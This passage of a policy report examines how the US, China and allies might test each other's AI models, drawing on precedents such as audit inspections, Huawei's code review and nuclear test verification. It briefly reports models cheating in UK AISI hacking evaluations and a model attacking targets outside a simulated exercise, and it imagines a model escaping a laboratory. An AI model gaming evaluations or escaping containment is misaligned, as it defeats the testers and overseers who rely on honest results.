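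None of these arrangements gives governments equal access to each other's models. Britain gives companies its findings in return for access, which works only if the company trusts the tester to report everything it finds. A government that discovers a universal jailbreak in GPT-5 could report it or keep it for its own spies. OpenAI evidently thinks that Britain reports what it finds. It could not easily check whether a Chinese institute had done the same, because a short list of flaws could come from an honest tester examining a good model or from a tester that had withheld the most useful flaws.

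But British testers cannot count on access. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. According to press reports the following spring, most had not given the British institute early access.

In June 2026, US government restrictions on Anthropic's models applied to foreign nationals in general, British officials as well as Chinese ones. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only around 20 organisations, which it did not name. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on the day OpenAI announced this release, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. It is not clear whether UK AISI lost access in those weeks, but it was testing both models by 25 July, so any interruption was short. Still, if the US government can unintentionally cut off its closest ally's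 testers, a Chinese institute would need a firm promise from Washington as well as an invitation from Anthropic.

### Governments that run the same tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the AI testing bodies of several governments. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as founding members. The members changed the name and narrowed the mandate to the science of testing at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United Kingdom now coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

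China was not a founding member of the network, and neither China nor the United States is listed as a participant in its 2025 joint testing exercises. Australia's government names Singapore, Japan and Britain as the leaders of both exercises, with Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also taking part, in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Without active American participation, the network would be a poor route to a deal between Washington and Beijing, but it could still supply the testing methods.

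The network has run three exercises, which come close to level three of the scale, where each government runs the same tests at home.

| Date | What the members tested | What they wanted to learn |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on two testing platforms | How differences in method affect the results |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Whether results change with the language, and whether automated graders agree with human ones |
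| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and hacking | How to test systems that carry out tasks on their own |

In the pilot, members recorded how they set up their tests so they could compare approaches and trace disagreements. The two platforms were Inspect, from Britain, and Moonshot, from Singapore (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presents its lessons as findings about method and process rather than about the model. That was sensible for a pilot, but an official deciding whether to accept a foreign certificate would want a numerical estimate of how much two competent testers are likely to disagree.

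The second exercise is the most relevant to China. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) set out to compare AI graders with human graders and to see whether the language of a test changes its results. CAISI later found that language had a large effect when it questioned Kimi K2 Thinking about Communist Party talking points in Chinese and English. American and Chinese testers could easily get different results from the same model just because each had translated the questions into its own language.

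In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which covers terminology and how to run an evaluation, track its results and debug it. Its advice belongs to level one, the exchange of methods. Because the document is public, a Chinese institute could follow it now without joining any group.

### How much results can differ

Mutual recognition, level four of the scale, would require two countries' tests to agree closely enough that one could replace the other. Some of the best evidence on whether tests agree that closely comes from testing the same model under slightly different conditions, and the Astra system card includes several such tests.

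| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on targets outside a simulated exercise (UK AISI) | Instructions do not mention internet access | 12.0% of runs |
| | Instructions more explicitly rule out internet access | 0.4% of runs |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons (OpenAI) | Refusals count as wrong | 63.3% |
| | Refusals count as right | 90.0% |
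| Virology troubleshooting (OpenAI) | Refusals count as wrong | 55.8% |
| | Refusals count as right | 63.1% |
| Virology troubleshooting (SecureBio, a research organisation) | Refusals left out | 57.8% |

In UK AISI's test, a change in the instructions made the worst behaviour thirty times less common. Two governments could therefore run the test on the same model with slightly different wording and reach opposite conclusions about whether it was safe to release.

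The laboratory test shows that testers can disagree about what the same set of answers means. OpenAI treats 80%, the experts' score, as its warning line. Astra falls well below that line if refusals count as wrong answers, but above it if they count as right. OpenAI prefers the second method because it wants to know what the model could do if someone got past the refusals. A regulator concerned with what ordinary users can get from the model might reasonably choose the first.

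The virology scores are more encouraging. OpenAI and SecureBio used different rules and perhaps different versions of Astra, but every figure is far above 22.1%, the average for human virologists, so both organisations would put Astra on the same side of any sensible threshold. Testers who use quite different methods can still reach the same conclusion when the results are far from the threshold.

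UK AISI has found that how much computing power testers allow an agent affects how capable it appears and how quickly the technology seems to be advancing. The institute also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a raw score can depend on whether anyone read the record of what the model did.

Agreement between countries is still possible. CAISI and UK AISI reached similar views of GLM-5.2, but they had the same weights and had worked together for two years. CAISI and a Chinese institute would have to build that experience first, which makes level four look premature. Level three would let them find out how far apart their results were before either had to rely on the other's.

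### The European Union's legal power

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, without an invitation. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but it did not postpone enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models.

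The Commission can go through the following steps with a developer:

1. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company.
2. The Commission requests documents or information. It has to state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, as the European Commission's *Article 91* sets out.
3. If the documents don't settle the matter, the Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it. It may appoint independent experts to do the work.
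4. It can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The preamble to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91*, lists these measures.

A company can shorten this process by offering to deal with a serious risk itself. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission can then make the promise binding and close the case, much as it does in competition law. That could suit a Chinese developer, which could change its model without a foreign regulator formally finding it at fault.

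The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It exempts open-weight developers from some of the paperwork unless their model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the largest Chinese models has taken about twice that, so publishing the weights would not exempt them.

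This is the only existing arrangement that approaches level six, a say over release. But the Commission does not approve models before launch, and its orders apply only in Europe. They also work much better on a hosted service than on open weights.

The Commission has begun with its mildest power, which is to request information. It asked more than 30 providers of general-purpose models about security and copyright, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. A list that long almost certainly includes the main American companies, and probably some Chinese ones, because few other countries have many such developers. It is unclear how individual companies responded. A company that answers questions about its copyright policy might still fight a demand to let officials examine its model.

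Such a demand could put a Chinese company in conflict with Chinese law. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bans giving data to foreign law-enforcement bodies without approval. It probably doesn't cover CAISI, but it is much more likely to cover the AI Office, which enforces a law and can seek fines. DeepSeek could face a European fine for refusing access and a Chinese penalty for granting it without approval. Beijing would then decide whether the evaluation went ahead, and its objections to the European investigation of JD.com suggest that it would not approve one automatically.

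### Which arrangement could reach China

| Arrangement | What it depends on | Main obstacle between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by invitation | The developer's trust in the tester, and its own government's consent | American companies suspect Chinese institutions of copying their models |
| Joint exercises | Agreement on a model and a set of tests | Neither government has proposed one, and the American role in the network has shrunk |
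| Legal power | The developer's wish to do business in the market | OpenAI and Anthropic stay out of China, and Washington wants to keep Chinese models out |

Market power looks like the most effective of these, but it would do little for either government. OpenAI might let European officials examine a model to avoid losing European customers, but it has no Chinese customers, so Beijing lacks this leverage. Washington has more, since some Chinese developers would like to sell to American companies. But it gives up that leverage when it bans their models outright, because a company has no reason to submit to a test if it will be kept out of the market whatever the results.

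Invitations are a little more promising, at least for Chinese models. Moonshot or Z.ai could ask a foreign institute to examine a model before release, as OpenAI does with UK AISI. Either company would risk less than OpenAI because it plans to publish the weights anyway. Britain might not be its first choice, because UK AISI publishes joint assessments with CAISI. Singapore, which helped lead the 2025 exercises, might be easier for Beijing to accept. For Anthropic to invite a Chinese institute would require a level of trust that Britain took years to earn, even as an American ally.

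A joint exercise is the least demanding option. CAISI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory could each download GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, run the same public tests in their own buildings, and compare the scores. No company would have to open an unreleased model, and neither government would have to trust the other's results, because each could rerun any it doubted. The exercise would reveal nothing about models still under development, but it would show how closely the two governments' testers agree. Each government would need to know that before it could accept a report on a model it had not seen.

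## When China and the United States have accepted foreign inspection before

China has admitted foreign inspectors, including Americans, several times. US officials have read the working papers of Chinese accounting firms since 2022. Beijing had obstructed them for most of the previous two decades. From 2010, British staff examined the source code of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, at an office in Oxfordshire. China also receives international inspectors at chemical plants and some nuclear sites. But in 2021 it rejected a World Health Organization plan to audit laboratories in Wuhan.

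None of these inspections involved an AI model, and each comparison is imperfect. The cases are still better evidence than official speeches, because Chinese officials had to decide whether to hand something over to foreign inspectors.

### The dispute over audit papers

A company that sells shares in New York must publish accounts audited by an outside accounting firm. After the Enron fraud, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to check the auditors. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's past audits and read the working papers, the notes and evidence behind the auditor's opinion. Foreign firms that audit US-listed companies are subject to the same inspections. According to Gary Gensler, who then led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, more than 50 jurisdictions had complied by 2022 and only mainland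 China and Hong Kong had not (Gensler, 2022, *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations*).

Chinese companies listed in New York even though China refused to let American regulators inspect their auditors. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes how that refusal hardened. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) limited American access to audit documents, citing national security. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) soon concluded that it was not seeing enough, and the pilot stalled. China's security concern had some basis, since the auditor of a state oil company may hold figures on its reserves, and the auditor of a taxi app may hold records of who travelled where.

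Yi Huiman, then China's top securities regulator, said in 2020 that China had never stopped companies from giving audit papers to foreign regulators, and his commission said it had repeatedly proposed joint inspections since 2019, according to Caixin Global's *China Urges Frank Dialogue on Cross-Border Audit Reviews* (2020). But the PCAOB wrote in its 2021 formal finding of obstruction that Chinese authorities had said access required a cooperative agreement, then taken positions that kept the two sides from completing one or carrying it out. Both accounts can be true, because a government can accept inspection in principle for years while the inspectors see almost nothing. The same could happen with AI testing if Beijing ever says it is open to "exchanges".

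In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that staff had invented roughly $300 million of sales. That December the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, passed by Congress, became law. It required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. The first year counted was 2021, so the bans would have started in 2024.

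About 200 Chinese companies were at risk. The Congressional Research Service valued them at $1.3 trillion, or about 2.5% of the American stock market.

Beijing began to change its position in the spring of 2022, after Chinese share prices fell steeply. In March the government promised to support overseas listings. In April the CSRC proposed dropping its own rule that Chinese regulators must take the lead in any on-site inspection. That month it also began helping with American requests for documents in three investigations, four months before any agreement. Officials were able to rewrite in a few weeks a law that had seemed a fixed obstacle in 2009.

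The Congressional Research Service thinks the threat of delisting "likely prompted" the deal, and Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, credited the law in PCAOB (2022). American officials have an interest in believing this, but the timing supports them, since the agreement came within 20 months of the new law, after 18 years of requests had achieved very little.

### Two accounts of the 2022 agreement

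The PCAOB signed the agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry on 26 August 2022. Neither side published the text, reportedly because Beijing asked the Americans not to. Each side issued its own description, and the Congressional Research Service put the two side by side.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB alone decides | The two sides communicate thoroughly when planning inspections |
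| Papers | Inspectors see everything, with nothing blacked out | Chinese authorities obtain the papers and pass them on |
| Interviews | Direct access to all the audit staff | Chinese authorities take part |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors may read a limited set of it but not take it away | The two regulators agree on how to use and protect it |
| Passing information to the SEC | No restriction | China's data laws govern access and transfers |
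| Reciprocity | Not mentioned | The terms bind both sides equally |

The row on sensitive data contains the most useful idea for AI. The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* says inspectors can see restricted material, such as personal details, "in camera", meaning privately and on the spot. Gensler says the PCAOB had already used such procedures in some other jurisdictions. These procedures let Washington claim full access and let Beijing say that sensitive data stayed under its control.

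Reciprocity also helped make the audit agreement acceptable to Beijing. CGTN (2022), the Chinese state broadcaster, reports the CSRC as saying that regulators from either country can inspect the relevant firms in the other. China Justice Observer adds that each side must help the other as far as its own law permits. In practice the inspections run one way, because American companies have hardly ever listed on mainland exchanges and Chinese regulators have few American auditors to inspect. Beijing's acceptance of this imbalance may be the most encouraging detail in the case for anyone who wants China to open its models. However, an AI agreement could not be one-sided so painlessly, because Chinese testers would very much like to see OpenAI's models.

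### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

China required the Americans to work from Hong Kong, where the inspections ran from September to November 2022. According to the PCAOB's fact sheet, over nine weeks more than 30 staff inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and read thousands of pages on eight audits.

The PCAOB used the inspections to test the agreement as well as the auditors. It chose audits of the kinds that Beijing had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned companies. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, the inspectors added another audit to their list. They also asked for two large document transfers, one halfway through and one at the end, to see whether the Chinese side would meet the deadlines, and it met both. South China Morning Post's *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese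 firms' audit records* reports that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access, and it withdrew its earlier finding of obstruction. The CSRC responded, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione, that the two sides could find a practical approach consistent with both countries' laws if they worked with "mutual respect, professionalism, and pragmatism".

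The finding comes from the body that negotiated the agreement, so some suspicion is fair, but the results suggest that the inspectors were willing to criticize the firms. In May 2023 they reported serious faults in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PricewaterhouseCoopers audits. Gensler had stressed that the finding concerned access, not the quality of the audits. Penalties followed, and by March 2024 the PCAOB had also punished three partners at KPMG's Chinese firm, as Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) notes among its earlier coverage.

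Beijing may also have kept its most sensitive companies out of reach through delisting. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York exchange. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of maintaining the listing. Whatever their reasons, delisting would eventually end their exposure to inspection.

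The access has lasted four years. Congress shortened the grace period from three years to two in December 2022, and the PCAOB can reconsider whether it has full access whenever it meets obstruction. Its inspectors now also work on the mainland. In October 2026 its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days there, watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC, Wu Qing. No previous head of the board had made such a trip. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) adds that Washington has been scrutinizing the agreement more closely, so its future is not entirely secure. Caixin reports that the United States will not lower its standards for China and that it makes continued full access the condition for cooperation.

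The audit case is closer to level four of the scale, where one government accepts the other's test results, than to level five, where each government tests the other's models. A Chinese firm audits the Chinese company's accounts, and American inspectors check the firm's work. Suppose a Shanghai institute tested DeepSeek's next model for hacking ability and wrote a report. Under a similar arrangement, CAISI could pick some of the institute's tests without warning, read the complete logs on a screen in Hong Kong and question the people who ran them, all without access to the model's weights. Washington would then have a reason to believe the report besides Beijing's word, which level four otherwise lacks.

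Two differences slightly weaken the comparison. Audit papers describe last year's business and give a rival nothing to build with, whereas the logs of a serious hacking test may contain working attacks. AI testers may also have less time. The inspectors needed nine weeks for eight old audits, while Moonshot set a deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights just 11 days after launching the model.

### Huawei's source code in Oxfordshire

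In 2005 BT, Britain's largest telephone company, chose Huawei to supply part of its new network. British officials worried that Chinese equipment might contain hidden ways in, and wanted to inspect the software. Huawei, which wanted the British business, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury in November 2010. The centre belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2016).

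Huawei owned the centre's building and paid the wages, but the staff who read the code were British and held security clearances, and the government's technical experts guided their work. After members of Parliament complained in 2013 that Huawei was in effect checking itself, the government set up an oversight board under a senior intelligence official and had outside accountants examine the centre's independence every year. Beijing does not seem to have objected. The centre operated without an agreement between governments, which makes it a good precedent for a test by invitation.

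The reviewers could read the source code, but because of how companies make software, they had trouble showing that the same code was running in British networks.

1. Programmers write source code, which other people can read and check.
2. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment carries out.
3. Huawei compiled its own binaries and shipped them to the telephone companies.
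4. To connect the two, the centre had to compile the source code itself and compare the outcome with the binary in the network.

The comparison works only if both sides use the same compiler, settings and component versions. Otherwise the binaries may not match even when the source code is the same. Huawei's processes were too untidy to ensure this. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* says the oversight board could not confirm that the code it had received was the code in the equipment, and that identical hardware in different parts of a network could be running different versions of the software. In principle, Huawei could have shown Banbury a clean version and sold another. Britain wanted the centre to be able "to routinely show equivalence" between the inspected and sold versions, according to the board, quoted in Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network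 systems*.

In 2019, nine years into the inspections, the board was still finding "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, which it did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state (Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019). One product contained 70 complete copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions, some old enough to have known vulnerabilities. Defects on that scale make a deliberate back door harder to find, because an inspector cannot tell a planted flaw from an accidental one. HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reports considerable progress during 2020 on matching the code, but no overall improvement in the quality of the software.

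In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could not vouch for products built with replacement chips, and in July the government told telephone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Huawei had allowed British inspections for ten years, but it lost the contracts mainly because of the American restrictions, which had nothing to do with what the reviewers in Banbury had found.

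Skadden points out that the 2019 report gave technical support to the concerns American officials had been raising about Huawei. Huawei had paid for a review that its opponents then used against it. A Chinese AI company such as DeepSeek might reasonably ask what it would gain from inviting foreign testers on the same terms.

Applied to AI, the Banbury arrangement would be a level-five review with access to the model's inner workings. It would take place in the reviewing country, and only one side would be inspected. The matching problem would remain, but in a milder form. Two files of weights are easy to compare, but a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can change it after the test, so outsiders would need technical proof that it had not.

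### Chemical plants and nuclear sites

China and the United States both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Each declares its relevant plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors to check that the declarations are true. China has received hundreds of these inspections. Joining also had a commercial benefit, because companies in a country outside the treaty would have had trouble buying and selling some chemicals.

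The convention protects trade secrets by letting the host limit what inspectors see. Under its rules on "managed access", which mostly matter for unannounced visits, a host can cover equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random. The host must then find another way to satisfy the inspectors about whatever it has hidden. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, though no country has done so.

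On paper, the United States has been more reluctant than China to accept inspection. When Congress passed the law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, it let the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples to laboratories abroad. These exemptions would make it harder for an American negotiator to insist that China give inspectors unrestricted access.

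China's one earlier experience of inspection in this field went badly. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, China agreed to a search in a Saudi port with American experts present. They found none of the chemicals, but the United States refused to apologise, and Chinese writers still cite the incident as an example of American bullying. The inspection settled the factual question but made relations worse. Routine visits to chemical plants, under rules that apply to everyone, have caused no comparable resentment.

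Nuclear inspections are more limited. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, while the five recognised nuclear powers need not. The United States and China, both among the five, nevertheless made agreements with the agency that took effect in 1980 and 1989. Each country lists the civilian sites it is willing to open, and can later remove a site from the list. The agency inspects only a handful of the listed sites, because it has limited money and little reason to check whether a country that openly has nuclear weapons is diverting material to make them.

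An equivalent for AI would let Beijing offer Moonshot's models and leave out anything its army uses. This would reveal little about the most dangerous systems, but it would give inspectors and hosts practice working with each other. Neither government would have to give up military secrets, which is probably why both could agree to this arrangement for nuclear sites when mistrust was high.

### Measuring a rival's nuclear tests

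The United States once let scientists from a hostile power, the Soviet Union, into one of its most secret sites. In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Senate did not ratify the treaty, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from far away. They suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, while Soviet scientists thought the American estimates were wrong.

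In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Soviet scientists brought their instruments to the Nevada test site in August, and Americans went to the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, the following month. Each host set off an explosion of between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Americans wanted to use a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The Soviet side preferred earthquake sensors, which can work from thousands of kilometres away. The two countries used both methods at both sites, so each could compare its rival's readings with its own.

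The cable could have picked up signals about the weapon's design, so the detailed rules that the two sides wrote afterwards let the host fit a device to block those signals. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

This is the most attractive precedent for AI. The two sides disagreed about measurement, as CAISI and DeepSeek do about how far DeepSeek's models lag. They ran the same tests in both countries with the rival's staff present, which combines levels three and five. The inspectors wanted a single number that the host was willing to give. A test of whether a model can break into a network also produces a number, but the full record of how it broke in reveals much more than the size of an explosion does.

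The political conditions were unusual. Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted the treaty, and their countries already had enough warheads to destroy each other several times over, so measuring one explosion threatened neither side's position. Neither Washington nor Beijing sees the AI race as similarly settled. China did not take part, so the experiment is better evidence of what the United States will accept than of how China behaves.

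### The study that China refused

China admitted one foreign team to investigate the origins of Covid-19. In January and February 2021, 17 international experts worked in Wuhan with 17 Chinese colleagues on a joint study with the World Health Organization (WHO). In their report, they called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the possibility of a laboratory accident needed more investigation.

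In July he proposed a second study, which would include audits of laboratories and research institutes in the area where the first cases appeared. Within a week Zeng Yixin, a Chinese vice-minister of health, said China could not accept the plan and called it disrespectful of common sense and arrogant towards science. Chinese officials said that the first study had already dealt with the laboratory theory, that they could not release some data because of patients' privacy, and that the search should move to other countries.

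The WHO could not penalize China for refusing the audit, and agreeing would have gained China only a better reputation abroad, if the laboratories turned out to be clean. The audit also rested on an accusation that American politicians had been making loudly for a year. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not provided the hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and the details of safety at the Wuhan laboratories that it had requested.

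This is the closest precedent for a request to inspect AI after something has gone wrong. If a Chinese model escaped from a laboratory's computers and damaged American systems, Washington would want to see the logs at once, and Beijing would have the same reasons to refuse as in 2021. Under an agreement that left inspection until after an incident, governments would be asking for access when refusal was most likely. Tests before release are easier to accept in this respect because nobody has done anything wrong yet.

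### When the source code was American

In early 2003 Microsoft agreed to let the China Information Technology Security Certification Center read the source code of Windows, and a laboratory for these reviews opened in Beijing later that year. The reviewers could look at the code but not change it. The access was part of a programme Microsoft had started for dozens of governments, partly because officials were thinking of switching to Linux, a rival system whose code anyone can read. Microsoft made the decision for commercial reasons, and the American government allowed it.

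Researchers in the West have since linked the centre to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. An American company therefore opened its most valuable product to a body that might have preferred to keep some of the flaws it found to itself. American officials today would probably cite this as a reason never to give a Chinese institute access to a frontier model. The case also shows that a company will take the risk if the market is large enough, but Anthropic and OpenAI stay out of China and so don't have that incentive.

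China met much more resistance when it tried to make disclosure compulsory. In late 2014 Chinese banking regulators told banks to buy "secure and controllable" technology, under rules that would have made suppliers hand over source code. American business groups protested in January 2015. In March President Obama criticised a related draft anti-terrorism law that would have required companies to surrender encryption keys. He said Beijing would have to change it if it wanted to do business with the United States. Chinese regulators suspended the banking rules in April. Later that year IBM reportedly let Chinese officials read some of its code in a secure room, without allowing them to take copies.

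The Americans objected that the rules would expose trade secrets to a foreign government and favour Chinese competitors. A Chinese official could have raised both objections, nearly word for word, against an American demand to see DeepSeek's unpublished weights. Washington later wrote its view into the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020. The agreement forbids its members to demand source code as a condition of selling software, with an exception for regulators carrying out a specific investigation or inspection. An AI review would have to fit roughly within that exception.

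### The cases compared

| Case | Leverage | Place of inspection | Secrecy terms | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese audits, from 2022 | About 200 companies could lose their New York listings | Hong Kong, later the mainland too | Inspectors read some data without taking it away | Equal on paper, one-way in practice |
| Huawei, from 2010 | British telecoms contracts | Huawei's centre in Britain | British staff with security clearances | None |
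| Chemical weapons, from 1997 | Easier trade in chemicals for members | Declared plants in each country | The host may cover some equipment | Same rules for both, with American exceptions |
| Nuclear safeguards, from the 1980s | Very little | Sites each country offers | Military sites stay off the list | Similar offers, made separately |
| Soviet and American nuclear tests, 1988 | A treaty that both leaders wanted | Each other's test site | Instruments limited to measuring the explosion | Full |
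| Second Covid-19 study, 2021 (refused) | None beyond reputation | Laboratories around Wuhan | Unsettled, with raw patient data in dispute | None |
| Windows, from 2003 | Sales to the Chinese government | Beijing | Reviewers read the code but cannot alter it | None |
| Chinese bank rules, 2015 (suspended) | Sales to Chinese banks | Unsettled | Suppliers feared for their trade secrets | None |

China agreed most readily when refusing would have hurt it and agreeing removed the threat. The audit law worked because it combined the threat of delisting with a promise that a company could keep its listing if its auditor let the inspectors in. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, now before Congress, offers no similar promise for Chinese models that pass a test. A promise like that would also be harder to believe today, because Huawei was banned even though the review went ahead.

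Beijing seems to care more about reciprocity in principle than in practice. It has accepted inspections that ran almost entirely one way, as long as a Chinese regulator had signed the agreement and could describe the two sides as equals. It also prefers inspections to go through a Chinese intermediary. The CSRC passed the audit papers to the American inspectors and arranged for the witnesses to appear, and an AI agreement would probably need a Chinese institute or the CAC in the same role. American officials disliked this arrangement in 2022, but they said it didn't stop them from seeing what they asked for.

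### Does China refuse foreign inspection on principle?

China has not held to a principle of refusing all foreign inspection. The audit inspections are enough to show this, since American inspectors reviewed the papers of Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, after China had cited national security as the reason for keeping those papers closed. The chemical inspections are further evidence, because they have continued through every crisis in US-China relations since 1997.

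China may still refuse to let a rival government examine technology that Beijing considers strategic, since none of these cases involved both a rival government and strategic technology. The audit inspectors were American, but they looked at accounts. Huawei's code was strategic, but the reviewers were British, the company had invited them, and relations between London and Beijing were friendly in 2010. A CAISI review of an unreleased Chinese frontier model would involve both. The October draft on exporting AI technology suggests that Beijing does see the largest models as strategic, although the draft's exemption for ordinary use from abroad suggests that Beijing objects less to foreigners querying the models than to their obtaining copies.

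US history supports much the same narrow claim about Washington. The United States let Soviet scientists into its nuclear test site, but only to measure something it was willing to reveal. When China wanted source code as a condition of sale, the US president publicly objected.

These cases also can't be used to estimate the probability that China would accept inspection. China accepted in most of the rows above that concern it, but those cases were chosen because they are famous and well documented. Governments seldom request an inspection when they are sure of a refusal, so many of the likeliest refusals never happen. The answer also depends on when one looks. A study of the audit dispute in 2019 would have recorded a firm Chinese refusal that had already lasted ten years.

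## Whether a model can be tested without giving away its secrets

Testers can already question a commercial AI model without seeing its weights or showing its developer the questions. Google and several partners reported such a trial in November 2026. The model was small, the chips and the cloud service came from American companies, and everyone involved cooperated. Nobody seems to have tried this with a frontier model, or between organisations whose governments accuse each other of theft.

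The technology matters most for level five of the scale, where governments test each other's models. It could also make a foreign test report easier to accept (level four) by showing that a particular model produced the reported score. To have a say over release (level six), each side would need to know that the model on sale is the one it tested. Exchanging methods (level one) needs no special technology.

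### Why inspection agreements are rare

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be better off if they agree to limits and let inspectors check them. Yet such agreements are rare. A country can remove its rival's fear of cheating by opening its bases to inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that countries refuse because inspectors learn more than whether anyone is cheating. An inspector looking for banned missiles at a base also learns how to attack it.

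An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman, who are political scientists, express the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving out a factor that discounts the future, the inspected state keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

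Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race, G is the gain from obtaining the weapons, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

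More inspection raises τ. If that were its only effect, some imperfect level of inspection would always be enough to deter cheating, however tempting cheating was. But inspection also improves the inspecting side's prospects in a war or an arms race. An agreement is possible only if the least inspection that deters cheating is still safe for the side being inspected. Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both sides can arm and inspect.

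Their evidence comes from three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while the US government was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

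Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and spies can see it in the shipyard. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have found out how low its stocks of war material were.

The third case is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators later settled on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

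The theory fits these cases well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and each has other possible explanations. They note that these arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it isn't evidence that fear of inspectors caused the spending. Vaynman's later book gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

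### What the theory implies for AI

Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar importance, because warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian goods. Frontier models pose the same problem as cyber weapons, since the same weights can be used to fix a bank's software or break into it. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this creates a dilemma for states, which want to restrain a technology's military use without giving up its civilian benefits.

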